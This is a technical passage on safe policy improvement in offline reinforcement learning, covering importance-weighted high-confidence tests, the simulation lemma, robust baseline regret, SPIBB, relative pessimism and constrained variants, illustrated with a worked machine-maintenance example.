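When there are decisions to make in many states, the sign of the gain usually depends on the occupancy again, and the baseline's values are usually unknown. General methods have to deal with both problems.

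### Reweighting whole runs

One solution avoids estimating transitions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) multiplies the return of each recorded run by the product of the probability ratios π'(a | s)/π(a | s) at all its steps. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's score, because the product corrects for the change in states as well as actions. The proof needs only a confidence bound for an average of independent numbers and does not use the performance-difference identity.

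The program chooses one candidate policy using a fifth of the runs and tests it on the rest. If it tested many candidates on the same runs, a bad one could pass by luck. If the candidate fails, the program reports that it has found no solution.

The weakness of this method is that the weights can have high variance. Suppose the workshop's log comes from running the machine hard half the time, and the candidate policy is "always hard". A recorded run has a nonzero weight only if the operator ran the machine hard at every working step. About 2 percent of 10-step runs meet this condition, but fewer than one in 10^15 100-step runs do.

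Thomas and colleagues compared three confidence bounds at δ = 0.05: a concentration inequality that adds no assumptions, a t-test, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data. On Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, they found a safe improvement with the concentration inequality from 900 runs, or from 400 when cross-validation kept the candidate from straying too far from the initial policy. The bootstrap could certify improvements from as few as 50 runs, but its stated error rate is only approximate. In practice, bad policies passed the test in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two domains, a small grid and an advertising problem built from a company's real data. On the grid, conservative policy iteration needed more runs than the researchers' plots covered to make a single change.

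The method can also run repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. The paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ, which at δ = 0.05 reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so no longer guarantees anything.

### The simulation lemma

The alternative is to estimate the rewards and transitions from the log and evaluate policies in the estimated model. The simulation lemma gives the resulting error. Let M be the true MDP, with r and P, and let M̂ be the estimate, with r̂ and P̂. For a single policy π,

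J(π, M̂) − J(π, M) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' ( P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) ) V_π(s') ],

where the states and actions come from running π in M̂, and V_π is its value in M. *Approximate Planning* treats this as a second version of the performance-difference lemma, in which the model changes instead of the policy. The telescoping proof still works: take a run in M̂ and add and subtract V_π at every step. The two models can also swap roles, so that the states come from the true MDP and the values from the estimate.

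Suppose 2 of 10 trials end in a breakdown, so the workshop's model has p = 0.2 instead of the true 0.3. At γ = 0.9, "always hard" scores 15.07 in the model, but its true score is 13.41. The machine works for 7.53 discounted steps in the model. At each of them, the model's breakdown probability is 0.1 too low, and a breakdown loses 2.44 under the hard policy. The error is therefore 7.53 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.44 = 1.65.

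For rewards between 0 and 1, *Approximate Planning* bounds the error by D/(1−γ)², where D is the largest error in any reward or next-state distribution, with distribution errors measured in L1 distance. Scaled to the machine's rewards, the bound is 40, about 24 times the actual error. It covers the case where every transition error moves the process between the best and worst conceivable values.

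### Comparing both policies in the same model

A cautious test accepts a new policy only if its lowest score over all models that fit the data exceeds the baseline's highest score. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject a policy that is better in every model. In the paper's example, both policies eventually take the same uncertain action. The new policy scores 11 or −9, and the baseline 10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, even though the new policy scores 1 more than the baseline in either model.

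They instead choose the policy that solves

max over π' of min over M of [ J(π', M) − J(π, M) ],

where M ranges over all models within a stated L1 distance of the estimate at each state and action. The distance shrinks as the number of records grows. The baseline has a difference of zero in every model, so the best policy's worst case cannot be negative. If the true model is in the set, the returned policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no margin ζ.

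The simulation lemma enters through their bound on the distance from the best policy π*:

J(π*) − J(π') ≤ 2γR_max/(1−γ)² × ( average model error under π* + average model error under π ),

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and the averages use the two policies' true occupancies. Simply solving the estimated model has a bound with the largest error at any state and action, and no guarantee of beating the baseline.

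Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst model for one given policy. The solution may also have to randomise. In one of their examples, an even mixture of two actions guarantees a gain of 0.5, but no deterministic policy guarantees any gain. If the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, as in the ten-trial example, the baseline has the same score in every model and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP, which is tractable.

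Their practical algorithm assumes the baseline's transitions are known even when they are not, so it has no formal guarantee. They tested it on a model of customers using a website and on trading electricity with a battery, where only the price movements were uncertain. With few samples, the optimal policy for the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline on the website problem. The practical algorithm stayed safe there and gave the best results in most of the battery tests, each averaged over only five runs.

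### Copying the baseline where data are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found a cheaper way to combine the two policies. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. A relaxed version may also reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action, but never raise it. Their example has four actions in one state:

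| Estimated value | Baseline | Records | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | too few | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | enough | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | enough | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fourth action looks best, but too few records support that estimate, so neither version uses it more often than the baseline did.

With |S| states, n actions and scores of size at most V_max, SPIBB is safe with probability at least 1 − δ for the margin

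ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) × √( (2/N) ln( 2|S|n 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ J(π', M̂) − J(π, M̂) ].

The proof applies the simulation lemma twice, once to each policy. The estimated model may be badly wrong about rarely recorded actions, but both policies take those actions with the same probabilities. The proof can therefore treat those actions as part of the environment and compare the policies only on well-recorded actions. This step requires that the baseline generated the data. The relaxed version changes the probabilities of rarely recorded actions, so the theorem does not cover it.

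The margin shrinks very slowly. For the machine at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, it reaches zero only when N is about 356,000, even if the model estimates the gain of 4.82 exactly. The ten-trial argument required far less data because it treated everything except p as known and used the exact loss from a breakdown. SPIBB's bound uses V_max in place of that loss, and its factor 2^|S| comes from requiring the whole next-state distribution to be accurate, whereas the simulation lemma requires only the average of V_π over next states to be accurate.

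More careful proofs can exploit this. For the related task of finding a near-optimal policy with a simulator, *Approximate Planning* uses the simulation lemma to get a sample size of order |S|²n/(1−γ)⁴, but reports that the optimal order is |S|n/(1−γ)³. Laroche and colleagues expected that a factor of 2 in their bound was unnecessary, but had not proved it.

The SPIBB experiments used much smaller thresholds. Each test on small MDPs was repeated 100,000 times with fresh data, and the results included both the overall mean score and the mean over the worst 1 percent of runs. On a grid of 25 squares, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Directly solving the estimated model improved the mean but fairly often produced very bad policies, even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that their estimates depended on one or two records. A robust method that maximised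 the worst-case score produced a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of heading for the goal. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, but at a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's margin for this grid is about 128 before subtracting the estimated gain. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not explain why it was safe here. On randomly generated MDPs with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe. With a poor baseline, they were too conservative on small logs, and ordinary learning was safe and performed better.

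For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of similarity to recorded states and combined SPIBB with a deep network. On a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved mean performance at every threshold of 1 or more, and improved the worst 10 percent of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict rule with one that permits slight changes to the probabilities of actions with few records. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove guarantees for cases where the baseline is unknown, as with records of human decisions, and must be estimated from the same log. They report that the estimated baseline performs almost as well as the true one would.

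### A decomposition for large problems

Counting records is impractical when states are continuous, so most methods for large problems learn an estimate f(s, a) of the action values instead. Write f(s, π') for the average of f over the new policy's actions, and define

Tf(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ f(s', π') ].

The difference f − Tf is the Bellman error, which is zero everywhere if f is the new policy's true action value Q_π'. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base their analysis on a version of the performance-difference identity that holds for any f. To derive it, apply the flow equation to the function f(s, π'), first with the new policy's occupancy and then with the old one's:

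E_π'[ Tf − f ] = (1−γ)( J(π') − E[ f(s₀, π') ] )

E_π[ f(s, π') − Tf ] = (1−γ)( E[ f(s₀, π') ] − J(π) ).

Adding the two equations removes the term for the starting state. Adding and subtracting f(s, a) in the old policy's average then gives

(1−γ)( J(π') − J(π) ) = E_π[ f − Tf ] + E_π'[ Tf − f ] + E_π[ f(s, π') − f(s, a) ].

Here π is the new policy and μ is the policy that generated the data. The first term is the average Bellman error on the logged data, and the third compares the two policies' actions in logged states. We can estimate both from the data. The second term is the Bellman error in the states and actions that the new policy reaches, which the log may not contain.

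Cheng and colleagues control the middle term by choosing f pessimistically. Call the third term L(π', f). For each candidate π', a critic picks the f that minimises

L(π', f) + β E_π[ (f − Tf)² ], with a weight β ≥ 0.

Suppose the critic's class of functions contains Q_π'. At f = Q_π' the Bellman error is zero, and L equals the true scaled gain by the identity with the two policies swapped. The minimum cannot be higher, so

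L(π', f) + β E_π[ (f − Tf)² ] ≤ (1−γ)( J(π') − J(π) ).

Comparing this with the decomposition shows that the first two terms add up to at least zero. Errors outside the data can therefore make the true gain larger than L, but not smaller once we include the measured error in the first term. The learner then picks the candidate with the highest L. The baseline has L = 0 for every f, so the chosen policy scores at least as well, with L ≥ 0.

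The workshop's log of gentle running shows the effect. Let β be large enough to make f fit the log exactly, and let x be the value that f gives to running a working machine hard. At γ = 0.9, L for "always hard" is then 0.1x − 0.859, and any x from 0 to 20 fits the log. The correct value, 13.41, gives L = 0.482, which is 1−γ times the true gain of 4.82. A critic that chose x = 20 would predict a gain of 11.4. The pessimistic critic chooses x = 0, so the workshop keeps running the machine gently. Recorded trials of hard running would determine x.

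The guarantee holds for every β, which matters because an analyst who has only recorded data cannot reliably tune it. At β = 0, the method does not use rewards or transitions and amounts to imitating the data policy. Cheng and colleagues contrast this relative method with absolute pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of J(π') alone and improves on the baseline only for well-chosen β. In one of their benchmark tasks, the relative method beat the data policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute method did so only for a narrow range of β.

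The result assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation and a function class that contains Q_π' for every candidate policy π'. With finite data, the guarantee holds only up to sampling error.

A similar calculation limits the distance from any comparison policy π*:

(1−γ)( J(π*) − J(π') ) ≤ E_π*[ f(s, π*) − f(s, π') ] + E_π[ f − Tf ] + E_π*[ Tf − f ].

The new policy's occupancy does not appear. The first term is the regret of an online-learning problem in each state, and exponential weights make this regret small on average over many updates. The other two terms are small if the data cover what π* does, so with a suitable β the learner can compete with the best policy the data cover. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same approach for policies that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem.

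Many practical methods keep the new policy close to the data policy. Han and colleagues combine several of them in one formula, which makes π'(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α) × π(a | s)^(λ/α). With λ = 0, the new policy may freely use any action the data policy sometimes takes. Setting λ = α gives a KL penalty, and with large λ the method imitates the most common actions. They adjust λ during training. Cheng and colleagues object that closeness constraints ignore the reward information in the log and so tend to be too conservative.

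### Cost limits without new data

In a constrained MDP, the program must also predict from the recorded data whether an untried policy will stay within the cost limits. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) applies the primal-dual approach to such data. It estimates each candidate policy's cost by repeatedly fitting the policy's action values to the recorded steps.

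*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) adds relative pessimism. The reward critic minimises the Bellman error plus L, as before, and the cost critic minimises the Bellman error minus L. The program therefore tends to underestimate a new policy's reward advantage over the data policy and to overestimate its extra cost. With enough data, the final policy is within order ε of the best reward and exceeds the cost limits by at most order ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Aiming for slightly stricter limits removes the excess. The data policy need not satisfy the limits.

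The required number of records grows as C²/((1−γ)⁴ε²), where C bounds the root-mean-square density ratio between any candidate policy's occupancy and the data. The data must cover every candidate, not just the best policy, because the program must determine whether each candidate's actual cost is above the limit before it can set the penalty.

In simulated robot tasks, the practical version of this method did not reliably stay within the cost limits. Its average cost was 0.93 times the limit on AntRun, but between 2.3 and 3.5 times the limit on AntCircle, BallCircle, BallRun and CarCircle. Hong and colleagues used neural networks and approximate optimisation in these tasks, so the theorem does not apply directly. For finite MDPs, Satija, Thomas and colleagues extended SPIBB to problems with safety constraints in 2021.

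### Finite horizons and average reward

The reweighting method of Thomas and colleagues applies directly to undiscounted episodes of limited length. The guarantees for robust baseline regret, SPIBB, relative pessimism and its constrained version assume discounted rewards, but the identities behind them carry over to the undiscounted case.

*Approximate Planning* shows that with H steps, the simulation lemma becomes a sum of the model's errors at each step. The three-term decomposition also becomes a sum over steps, with a separate f for each step and f = 0 after the last. If the transitions change from step to step, the program has to estimate each step's transitions separately, so it needs about H times as many runs for the same accuracy.

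For the average reward, Cao's formula already compares any two chains, whether they differ in policy or in model. It therefore contains the simulation lemma:

ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π, M) = E[ r̂ − r + Σ_s' ( P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) ) h_π(s') ],

with states from π's stationary distribution in M̂ and the bias h_π from M. The decomposition also holds for a unichain MDP, with Tf = r − c + E[ f(s', π') ] for any constant c and no factor 1−γ on the left.

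The statistical part is harder. The new policy's action values satisfy Tf = f only if c = ρ(π'), so the critic has to estimate the average reward of an untried policy along with f. The theorems above assume independent records, but the records usually come from one long run, so the amount of information in them depends on the mixing time. Slow chains also need more data because the relevant events are rare. On the slow machine, estimating a breakdown probability of 0.003 takes about a hundred times as many trials as estimating a probability of 0.3 with the same relative accuracy.

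Irreversible failures are the hardest case. In the earlier example, each hard step has a 1 percent chance of wrecking the machine, so ten trials will include no wreck 90 percent of the time, and the workshop could then wrongly certify the switch. More trials lower the upper limit on the chance of a wreck but never bring it to zero, and any positive chance reduces the long-run average reward to zero. The workshop therefore cannot certify the switch from a finite log unless it already knows that hard running cannot wreck the machine.
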